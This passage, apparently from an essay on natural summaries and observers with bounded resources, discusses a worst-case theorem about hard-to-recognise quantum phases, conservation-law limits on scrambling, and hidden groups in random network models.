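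The states in these proofs were deliberately constructed. A physical system usually settles into its lowest-energy state, and in ordinary matter the energy depends on interactions among a few particles at a time. For a scrambled state to have the lowest energy, the interactions have to involve whole patches at once. Schuster and colleagues call their theorem a worst-case statement and point out that people recognise liquids, solids and magnets every day. It is not known whether ordinary interactions can produce phases that are equally hard to recognise.

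### Typical matter and unusual examples

A defender of redundancy-based accounts can reply that a few specially scrambled states are weak evidence about typical matter. Physics gives this reply some support. Near many phase transitions, theorists expect a magnet's total magnetisation to shrink only as a power of the correlation range, so an observer could still detect it with a moderate number of measurements.

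Conservation laws also limit hiding. A process that conserves a continuous quantity, such as energy or electric charge, can move it only a short distance in a short time, so low-depth circuits that obey such a law can't look completely random. The quantities that can't be hidden quickly, such as energy, are the ones the telephone theorem picks out as natural summaries. But this limit applies only to brief scrambling, and a system may hide other information while its energy remains visible.

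The everyday success that Schuster and colleagues mention is weaker evidence than it seems, because we are only familiar with phases that somebody managed to recognise.

The worst-case reply doesn't apply to the networks, because the conjectures about them concern typical cases. If the conjectures are right, almost every network drawn from the model in the hard range has groups that bounded observers can't find, even though there is no key and no designer. It is uncertain how many real networks resemble the model and fall in that range. An observer can also get past the upper edge of the range by collecting more links, so a group that is hidden in a small survey may be obvious in a larger one.
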